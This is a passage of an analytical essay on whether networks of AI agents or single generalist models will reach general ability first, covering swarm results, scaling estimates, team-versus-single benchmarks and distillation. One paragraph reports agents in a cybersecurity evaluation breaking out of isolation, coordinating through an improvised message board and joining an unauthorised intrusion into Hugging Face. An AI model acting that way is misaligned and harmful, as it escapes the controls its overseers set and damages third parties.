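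Reed's formula also leaves out the work of finding the useful groups. Ten agents can form 252 teams of five, and 100 agents can form about 75 million. If only one of those teams could do a particular job, an orchestrator that tried one team per second might need more than two years to find it. Good descriptions of the agents would shorten the search, but then the quality of the descriptions would matter more than the number of possible teams.

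### Transaction costs and the size of firms

Whether agents use the available links depends partly on the cost of using them. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate people, because using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. A firm does a job itself when that is cheaper than buying it, and grows until organising one more job internally would cost as much as buying it from outside.

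Suppose A can extract the figures itself for 8 cents or pay C 5 cents to do it. If finding C and checking its work costs another 4 cents, A does the job itself. If a standard cuts that cost to 1 cent, A delegates. Standards can therefore lead agents to delegate much more. But in this example A could have done the work anyway, so the network has become cheaper without becoming more capable. If A couldn't do the work at all, it might pay for C's help even at the higher cost.

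Lower costs also don't necessarily favour an open network over a designed one. MCP and A2A make it cheaper to hire an outside agent, but they also make it easier for a company to connect its own. AI may make central management cheaper too, because a head office can use it to collect and use information that only local managers once had.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the timing of patchwork AGI depends on the cost of deploying agents. They cite the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology, such as electricity, first spend time and money reorganising, so their measured productivity falls before it rises. If deploying agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general intelligence emerges later. If standards reduce the friction to almost nothing, they think "hyper-adoption" could make the agent economy complex very quickly.

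The J-curve seems to favour the single-model path. A laboratory can test a new model for general ability before any customer reorganises around it, whereas an open network becomes capable only as owners connect their agents and learn to rely on them. A delay of two or three years would let laboratories release several more generations of models. MCP's growth shows that installing the software takes little time, but reorganising a company around it may take much longer.

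### The coordination threshold

Imas, Koh and Legg, whose essay on economic transformation came up earlier, worked out the underlying model in a longer paper. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a team works as it grows. In their illustrative example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *c* has

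> output per worker = *L* · e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) · (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. If *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people have to divide their attention among more colleagues. Output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. When *c* is 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, output per worker always rises with firm size, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". In a large enough market, one giant AI firm would then take over, growing past the limit on firm size that Coase described. They present this as a scenario, not a forecast, and they think current AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating.

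The example also illustrates complementary skills. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low when either score is low, so a coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A balanced team averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. The paper calls this "mosaic intelligence", and it lets human teams outperform an AI that is better than the average person working alone. But a generalist scoring 5 in both skills would match the team's competence, despite being much worse than the coders at coding and the writers at writing.

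The patchwork hypothesis depends on a network of different AI agents, but in this model all the AI workers are copies with the same skills, and only the people differ, so the threshold applies to groups of copies. The reasons for thinking AI might cross it also apply mainly to copies, which share weights and an objective and can pass on their complete working state. Agents that connect through A2A typically have different owners and aims, and they keep their memories private. If coordination improves as the paper describes, it will probably do so first inside one company.

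Crossing the threshold also wouldn't make narrow agents general. Coordination multiplies a team's output but doesn't raise its competence. If the agents can barely write, the harmonic mean stays close to zero even when many of them coordinate perfectly. A firm of supercooperative but narrow agents could make a vast quantity of one product and still be unable to make another.

Most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination, as Imas notes, so evidence of a threshold might appear in companies before it appears in published test scores. This is a good reason to test groups of agents, but it doesn't imply that a group will show general ability before a single model does.

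### Moltbook as a test of an open network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people may watch but not take part, opened in January 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that lets a model act for its user on the user's computer. elsiejang1's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* reports that more than a million agents registered within days. They debated philosophy, swapped technical capabilities, drafted a constitution and invented a parody religion called Crustafarianism. The economist Alex Tabarrok thought these were emergent properties that few had predicted, and wrote that "The emerging superintelligence isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network."

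elsiejang1 disagrees that Moltbook was a patchwork AGI, because its members were overwhelmingly copies of the same Claude model in the same scaffold. Their apparent culture might simply be one model's habits, repeated many times. This seems the better reading. The agents certainly produced behaviour that nobody had scripted, but a constitution or a parody religion is something one Claude model could write by itself when asked.

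The number of members is no better as evidence. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites an analysis that found more than 770,000 registered agents, about 90,704 of them active over three weeks. By Metcalfe's formula, a network of all the registered agents would be worth about 72 times as much as a network of the active ones. Neither count shows whether interaction created a new ability. Testing that would require comparing the network with a single agent that had the same tools and budget, on tasks with clear right answers.

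Agents can gain technical capabilities from one another through the network, but this exchange also reduces the differences that a patchwork depends on. If one agent posts a useful script and a thousand others install it, each of the thousand becomes more general, and they all have the same new ability.

Capable agents can also organise without a standard or a platform, though a group can spread mistakes as easily as skills. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test graded them. About 700 of them also took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

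A designed marketplace might be a better test of the open network than Moltbook. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes one from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually develop specialised roles. Its developers applied it to mathematics, finance, scientific research and computer hardware. Like Baum's economy of simple programs, it has tasks and rewards, which Moltbook mostly lacked. But as in Puelma Touzel's model, agents don't gain new abilities by taking on roles.

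### Who gains from the standards

The main objection to the argument from standards is that one generalist model gains as much from them as a network does. If 200 tools become available through MCP, the generalist can use all of them. The network may then be able to do more, but so can its strongest member, and the patchwork hypothesis depends on the difference between what the two can do. Standards could bring both *T*_group and *T*_single forward without changing which comes first.

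Recent uses of MCP fit this objection well. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier gave music production software as an example of what current systems struggle with. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe an MCP server for one such program, Ableton Live, which Ben Schoepke built to make music by voice. The server lets an agent work on a track without navigating the screen. This removes an obstacle for any model that connects to the server, though it doesn't improve the model's musical ability.

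Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces a public beta in which MCP servers provide skills alongside their tools. A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of work. An accounting company that might have offered a specialist agent could instead publish its procedures as a skill, which a generalist agent would read when needed. This works only if the expertise can be written down and the generalist can follow the instructions.

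Supporters of networks can reply that a standard lets agents work together while their owners stay separate. Huawei's assistant can start a WeChat call through A2A, but only with authorization on both sides, and Tencent still controls WeChat. A hospital may be unable to send its records to an outside company. A bank may want the operator of a loan-approval agent to be legally responsible for its decisions. Permissions, liability and limits on sharing data might keep this work divided among many agents, even if one model could do all of it.

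This is a strong argument that the economy will contain many separate agents. It is a much weaker argument that they will have different abilities, because the hospital, the bank and Tencent could all use the same generalist model, each with its own data and permissions. A bank that doesn't want its agent to have had access to a competitor's files needs an agent with separate memory, but not separate weights. The result would be a large network of processes that all run a single model.

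Separate ownership matters more when an owner uses private data to train a model that nobody else can copy. A drug company might train a model on decades of unpublished failed experiments and sell the model's answers through A2A while keeping the data and weights to itself. A frontier laboratory couldn't give its own model the same ability just by adopting the standard. It might be able to buy many answers and train on them, unless the drug company forbade this in its contract.

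## What large agent teams achieved, and what their size contributed

Each of the largest agent teams of 2026 was run by a single laboratory, rather than combining private specialists from many owners. The agents in each team seem to have been copies of one general-purpose model. These teams produced two of the year's best-known scientific results, so they are a good place to look for abilities that a group has and its members lack.

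### The Navier–Stokes proof

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 5 September 2026, a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it could if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

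According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents all ran on one unreleased model, which OpenAI was still training and replaced with a newer version partway through. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After one group succeeded, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

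People made some of the important decisions. Nearly 100 agents had unexpectedly solved an easier problem, on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, after about 50 hours of work. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas for new prompts, and the winning group had this help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Earlier human work may also have helped. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a possible approach, according to Scientific American.

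The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its prompt after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. That is roughly the length of a short novel, so each agent did most of its work alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof cost "millions of dollars".

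This is the swarm of copies from the four scenarios. OpenAI steered the groups towards different approaches, but every agent had the same weights apart from the mid-run update, so no agent had mathematical knowledge that the others lacked. It is harder to say whether the group could do something its members couldn't, because OpenAI reports no comparison run in which one agent, or ten, had the same help and more time.

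### A search through DNA databases

In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what it did. CNN reported that month, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had said in September, according to *The New York Times*, that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts. Mestre thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

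This team was probably a swarm of copies too. Claude is a family of general-purpose models, so the team could have mixed larger and smaller ones, but that would hardly make it a network of specialists. Like most searches, the task also divides easily. If the team wasted no work, a single agent could have done the same search in about two years and three months, so the team's size saved a great deal of time but isn't evidence of a new skill.

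### Results from single prompts

A month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

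The software behind a single prompt can start several agents. But for most of these problems, nobody moved agents between groups or passed ideas from one group to another. The manuscripts suggest that much of the mathematical ability in OpenAI's larger effort was already in the model. The swarm may still have been necessary, because Navier–Stokes was surely harder than most of the 4,000 problems and the October model may have been stronger.

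### What ten times as many agents is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the value of extra agents in a short essay, *Swarm Scaling*. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 475*. Ord treats a swarm as another way to use more computing on a problem while the model is running, like letting one agent think for longer. He therefore asks how much longer one agent would have to think to do as well as the swarm.

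Suppose *N* agents produce *t* tokens each. In Ord's analysis, they do as well as one agent that produces

> *t* · *N*^λ

tokens. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work on the same thing get in each other's way. If λ were 1, ten agents would be worth ten times the tokens of one. Ord finds that they are worth only three to five times as much, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70. In one of Ord's examples, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore produced half as many, and because they worked in parallel, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

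Each further tenfold increase multiplies the value by three to five. Going from one agent to 10,000 takes four such increases, so 10,000 agents would do 3^4 to 5^4, or 81 to 625, times the work of one agent. The table applies the same rule to the teams described above.

| Result | Agents | Time taken | Equivalent in one agent's work | Time one agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | About 100 | 50 hours | 9–25 times | 19–52 days |
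| CRISPR-like system | About 950 | 21 hours | 26–121 times | 23–106 days |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 81–625 times | 10 months to 6 years |

These figures are illustrative. They extend the rule far beyond the swarms for which anyone has measured λ, and they assume that every agent worked at the same speed for the whole period. The DNA search probably wasted less effort than the rule implies, because it is easy to divide among agents. Even so, the last row shows how much a swarm can matter in practice, since nobody would run one agent for six years when a better model is likely to appear within months.

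The formula also equates what a swarm can do with what one agent could do with more tokens. If it holds, a single agent given enough tokens and time can match any swarm of its copies, so the swarm adds speed but no ability that its members lack.

But it could fail for very long tasks. An agent that works for months produces far more text than fits in its context, so it has to rely on summaries of its earlier work, and it may stop improving. It may also keep refining its first approach and never try a better one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives a related example of five independent subtasks. If one agent does them in sequence, its context is still full of the first four when it reaches the fifth, while five agents would each hold only what they need. Developers can fix some of this without a team. The agent could save its result and clear its context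 before starting the next subtask, much as each agent in the Towers of Hanoi experiment saw only the current position.

### Speed and intelligence

In Ord's formula, every tenfold increase in the number of agents helps as much as the last. Naam is more pessimistic about swarms. He suspects that the gains from extra agents level off on harder problems, and he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. One would expect the gains to level off if the copies all have the same gaps.

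Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about swarms, because a shortage of computers could have limited the number of experiments, and because the figures measure how much AI each researcher used, not how many agents worked on one problem. Naam acknowledges that the experimental data are thin and leave open whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs.

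A swarm solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, which seems to count against Naam. But OpenAI said it decided to try the problem partly because of a "step change" in the new model's performance. Without results from a smaller team on the same model, or a swarm of the same size on an older one, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the swarm and how much from the model. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

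The returns to size could also improve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide and integrate it. Software for running agent teams is one such technology. Clark also expects larger gains as agents learn to coordinate. If this is right, the value of λ for the teams of 2026 need not hold for later ones.

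Software projects show how much that technology may need to improve. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a swarm at the coding company Cursor that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, across several web development tasks, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and higher in larger teams. That finding covers only token use, and a larger team may still build something better.

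### A simulated swarm

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) uses simulations to study how the structure of a task limits a swarm. Each simulated task resembles a search for a better way to train a model. It is a network of steps, and a step can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step. Near the start, about five in six new variants beat the version they came from, compared with about one in three in the deepest layer.

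Chai fitted parts of the model to two real experiments, in which AI searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator. In both, the best result lay more than 90% of the way down the network. An agent can't jump straight there, so a large team can still wait a long time for the best result.

By a rough estimate from Chai's settings, all the steps of a typical task together take about 3,000 times as long as the first step, and the shortest possible route through all 17 layers takes about 94 times as long as the first step. Unlimited agents could therefore finish the task at most about 32 times as fast as one agent, and beyond some point extra agents would have nothing to do.

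The agents could, however, start over. Chai also simulates independent attempts at the same task, which lead to different networks of steps. About one network in six contains a result that scores at least 0.95 out of 1, while the best result in a typical network scores about 0.83. Ten independent attempts would include at least one of the better networks about 84% of the time (1 − (5/6)^10). So a swarm can reach a better result than one agent that makes a single attempt, but one agent could also make ten attempts in succession.

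Chai measures both the share of steps completed and the best score, which is useful because a swarm can do much better on the first than on the second. The simulated agents all have the same skills, though, so how long a step takes depends on its depth and on chance, not on which agent does it. The model can therefore represent swarms like OpenAI's, but not teams in which one agent can do a step that another can't.

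### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* is a simulation, and the two discoveries had no comparison group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes one, on a smaller scale. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools and prompts and a similar total token budget.

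They tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team debates until its agents agree, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to each other. The table gives average scores across the models. The last two columns show the percentage change from the single agent's score, so a rise from 40% to 60% would appear as +50%.

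| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

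Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but every kind of team did much better in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft.

The records of individual runs help explain why. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens that they needed for thinking. In financial analysis, a single agent searched one source after another and examined none of them in depth. The team had one agent for regulation and news, one for company filings and one for the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

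This task resembles the four-agent financial report described at the start, and its result is the study's best evidence for teams. Google's models improved from 28% to 74% on average when they worked in centralised teams. But the members of each team ran on the same model, so the improvement came from how the teams organised the work. The result of Xu and colleagues suggests that a single agent told to cover the same three areas in turn might have gained much of that improvement. The study's five designs didn't include that comparison.

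Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams would lose their advantage as models improve. Two results weaken the evidence for that exact threshold. Single agents scored 62.9% on the office tasks, yet decentralised teams still did slightly better. The statistical term that represents the threshold is also not significant in a stricter analysis that accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

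The study's small token budgets limit what it can show about large swarms. Each team had about 4,800 tokens per trial, while each agent in the Navier–Stokes group produced roughly 13 million. With so few tokens, messages between agents soon leave too few for the task itself. The largest team also had only nine agents, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

The tests of mixed teams bear more directly on whether different models can combine their skills. On the web search benchmark, Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, some from the same company and some from different ones. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the strong model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. One exception was a team of Anthropic models with a weak orchestrator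 and strong workers, which scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. But all the models were generalists, so a weaker member usually had few skills that a stronger one lacked.

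## Whether generalist models will take over the network's functions first

When a network gains an ability that no single model has, the laboratories that train general models can try to build it into their next one. AI becomes lumpier, in Hanson's sense, when one system absorbs what several did before. Laboratories plan some of this absorption, and some is a by-product of ordinary training.

### Learning that transfers between tasks

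A general model can get better at one task by practising another, whereas a network of specialists has to acquire each skill separately. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on its model of the same name, gives a small but clear example. After Moonshot rewarded the model for right answers on visual tasks, such as counting objects and reading charts, its scores on text-only tests also rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on a broad test of knowledge, from 84.3% to 86.4% on PhD-level science questions, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on questions about long documents.

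These gains are only about 2 percentage points each, but they go against one of the arguments for specialists. Liao and colleagues argued that a model trained on many tasks ends up as a compromise that is best for none of them. If that had happened here, training on images should have made the model somewhat worse at text.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but the systems later lose to simpler methods that improve as computing gets cheaper. In chess, for example, programs based on human ideas about strategy lost to programs that searched deeply. Sutton gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving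 with more computing.

When designers have one agent plan, another write code and a third check it, they are also building in human understanding of how to divide work. If Sutton is right, a model trained on enough tasks will eventually find better ways to work than its designers did.

But Sutton's argument counts against hand-built workflows more than against networks in general. Running 10,000 agents in parallel is another way to use more computing, and developers can train a team of agents just as they can train a single model. Sutton also doesn't say how long human knowledge "helps at first". That period could last for months or decades, and a network might reach general ability during it.

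### Longer contexts and practice with tools

Tomašev and colleagues expected a group of agents to bypass bottlenecks such as limited context and limited access to tools. Laboratories have been working on both. Moonshot first trained K2.5 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and later on sequences of up to 262,144. A model with a longer context can process more of a task itself instead of handing parts to other agents.

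Early agents often learned about their tools only from the prompt. Developers now give models practice with tools during training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* proposes starting this practice before the final stages of training, because a model otherwise has to learn many new behaviours at once while also learning to imitate experts. *A²FM* trains one model to decide whether to answer a question immediately, reason about it at length or use tools, a decision that a router would make in a network.

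### Distilling a team into one model

Developers can also train a model directly on what a team does. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the output of another system, the teacher. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mostly used a team of five debating agents as the teacher, all running on the same model. In each round, every agent read the others' reasoning and revised its own. *AgentArk* kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and gave priority to cases where an agent had corrected a mistake after criticism.

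They then trained smaller models on these debates in three ways. The simplest was to train the smaller model to imitate the reasoning and the final answer. The second was to train it on up to three different correct solutions to each problem. The third, and most reliable, was to train a separate model to score each step of an argument, then reward the smaller model for steps that scored well.

Distilling a debating team of agents into a single model improved that model by 4.8% on average across 120 experiments. It still performed slightly worse than the team, but required running only one agent. The average gain was 4–6% on the kinds of problems used in training and 1–3% on others. Medical exam questions benefited least, probably because they depend more on factual knowledge than on reasoning. Enlarging the team to 10 or 20 agents slightly improved a student model with 8 billion parameters,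 but sometimes made one with 0.6 billion worse.

Some of the improvement may have come from the teacher's size, because each debating agent had 32 billion parameters. The agents were also copies of one model, so the students could learn the benefits of discussion but not how to combine different kinds of knowledge. The evidence for teams of different models is weaker. When Luo and colleagues used debates between models from different families, two of the three methods raised one score by only about half a percentage point.

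AgentArk leaves out tools, which are central to *Chain-of-Agents* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO. Its teacher was OAgents, a multi-agent system that can search the web and run code. The OPPO team recorded which agent acted at each step, what it was reasoning about and what it produced. They rewrote each record as one continuous transcript, with labelled passages for planning, thinking, using tools and reflecting. They discarded transcripts that had wrong answers or fewer than five steps, and removed some of those in which no agent reconsidered its work. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the remaining transcripts, then rewarded it for right answers on new attempts.

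The student scored 55.3% on GAIA, the set of questions for AI assistants, compared with 58.3% for OAgents running on GPT-4.1. Imitation alone had brought it to 50.5%. On a sample of ten questions, too few for a precise estimate, the student used about 24,000 tokens per question and OAgents used about 156,000. The student came close to its teacher's score with far fewer tokens, so it had learned most of what made the team useful. A version trained only on code and mathematics could also use a web search tool it had never seen in training, once it had read the tool's description.

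Distillation always starts with a team of agents that already has the ability, so when a generalist model takes over a network's functions this way, the network comes first. Distillation also requires the team's transcripts, which the separate owners of an open network may refuse to share.

### A model that directs copies of itself

Kimi K2.5 also performs the orchestrator's function. Unlike the external orchestrators that Nielsen, Su and their colleagues trained, it is a general model that learned to create subagents and assign work to them. The subagents are copies of the same model, and according to Kimi's announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 of them across 1,500 tool calls.

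Only the orchestrator learned during this training. The subagents were frozen copies from earlier points in the model's development. If both had been learning, a wrong answer could have come from a bad division of the task or from bad work on one part, and it would have been hard to tell which behaviour to correct. The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

> reward = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf

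The last term, *r*_perf, measures success on the whole task. The first, *r*_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to end up doing everything itself. But it could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only *r*_perf counted.

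Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which measures how long the work takes when agents run in parallel. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 20, the stage has 21 critical steps. Dividing the subagents' 30 steps evenly among them would reduce that to 11, while adding a fourth subagent with no real work would not reduce it.

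| Test | K2.5 as one agent | K2.5 directing copies |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Moonshot designed its own test to reward parallel work, so the other two tests are better evidence.

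Most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp seems to come from better use of memory. K2.5 scored 74.9% as a single agent when the software discarded its history instead of letting it overflow the context. That accounts for 14.3 points of the gain, and the swarm scored 3.5 points higher. *Kimi K2.5* describes the swarm as a form of context management, since each subagent keeps its own notes and returns only what the orchestrator needs.

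Other general models can direct subagents too. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but didn't save proportionally more time by doing so. If we count sets of weights, a swarm of this kind is close to a single model, and organising a team has become one of that model's skills.

### From special systems to general models

Two contests from 2024 and 2025 allow before-and-after comparisons. They are old by the standards of December 2026 but useful because their rules and dates are clear.

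In September 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming, and its researchers had built a strategy for using it. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, grouped similar ones, ranked the groups and submitted the best 50, which was the limit. It scored 213 points out of 600, better than 49% of contestants (El-Kishky 2024, *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*). With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of 359.71.

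OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model without the hand-built strategy. Saengja, in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, reports that it scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI still chose which programs to submit, but with one simple rule instead of the elaborate strategy. According to a Chinese translation of OpenAI's paper, *OpenAI 论文:使用大型推理模型进行竞技编程*, o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce.

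At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's system outscored all but five of the 330 human participants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that OpenAI used several general models and didn't train one specially for the contest. The best of them had recently reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged for programming.

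Mathematics is a better comparison for the patchwork hypothesis, because the specialized system there combined two specialists with different weaknesses. In July 2024, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which does only geometry, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits.

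By 2026, such results no longer required an unreleased model from a leading laboratory. K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 96.1% on a competition for strong American high-school students and 85.0% on a set of contest-style programming problems. In October 2026, a general model made progress on hundreds of research problems, mostly from single prompts. Laboratories still check proofs with one component from 2024, the separate program Lean, which AlphaProof also used.

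Neither comparison fully tests whether a generalist model can replace a network of specialized agents. o1-ioi was one model with a selection procedure, so o3 replaced its extra training and hand-built strategy, not the skills of a varied team. In mathematics, people did part of the work for the earlier system by translating the problems, so its two specialists had not shown the complete ability by themselves.

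### Abilities that stayed outside

General models haven't taken over every specialised task. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Six years later, language models still call a specialised program to make such predictions. That program learned from databases of protein sequences and three-dimensional structures, and it outputs coordinates for atoms, so training on text and images may not transfer well to this task.

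Laboratories also have little reason to train a general model in a skill it can easily use as a tool. Making the model as good as AlphaFold at predicting protein structures would take a lot of training, only to replace a quick call to another program. The fact that general models haven't absorbed this skill may therefore be better evidence of laboratories' incentives than of what is possible. People can't predict protein structures unaided either, so this case doesn't directly affect when AGI arrives.

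Looking up facts is closer to ordinary human work. On one test of factual recall, K2.5 answered 36.9% of questions correctly from memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with them. A larger model could remember more, but its weights would still lack information about events after its training. That information has to come from outside the model, but a passive tool such as a search engine can supply it.

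A resistant case would matter most for the patchwork hypothesis if it were a human cognitive skill that some specialized agent has but that general models can neither learn nor get from a passive tool. None of these cases clearly fits that description.

### How long the lag is

For any one ability, the absorption lag is the gap between the two arrival dates:

> *L* = *T*_single − *T*_group

The group's lead, *L*, can't be negative if the group makes good use of the best single model, and a positive *L* means by definition that the group came first. This also holds for general capability as a whole, where *T*_group + *m* ≤ *T*_single means that *L* is at least *m*. Almost everyone could agree that *L* will be greater than zero, so the dispute is about whether it will be long enough to matter.

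| Ability | Date for the multi-component system | Date for the single model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level programming score with 10,000 submissions per problem | September 2024 | By February 2025 | At most 5 months |
| Gold-level programming score with 50 submissions | Not reached by o1-ioi | By February 2025 | None |
| 28 points at the mathematical olympiad | July 2024 | By July 2025 | At most 12 months |
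| OAgents' score on GAIA, matched by its own student | June 2025 | 3 points short in August 2025 | More than 7 weeks |
| Protein-structure prediction | 2020 | Not by December 2026 | About 6 years so far |

The lags are rough because they are based on when the results were published. For programming, the order depends on the exact ability. The specialized system was a few months ahead in reaching gold level by submitting thousands of programs, but the general model was the first of the two to reach gold level under the contest's rules. The GAIA estimate uses Hugging Face's dates for the two papers, 17 June and 6 August. It applies only to that student model, and a stronger general model may already have matched the team.

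A list like this also makes lags look longer than they usually are, because people notice a before-and-after pair only if the specialized system came first. Nobody built a network of specialists that could explain jokes before language models learned to, so joke explanation has a lag of zero and isn't on the list.

A single model could take years to match the group in one ability and still become general soon after the group does. Suppose general AI required only two abilities. The group gains the first in month 0, and the single model matches it in month 24. The group gains the second in month 30, and the single model matches it in month 32. The group therefore becomes general only two months before the single model. With more abilities, the group's overall lead is at least the lag for the last ability it acquires and at most the longest lag for any ability.

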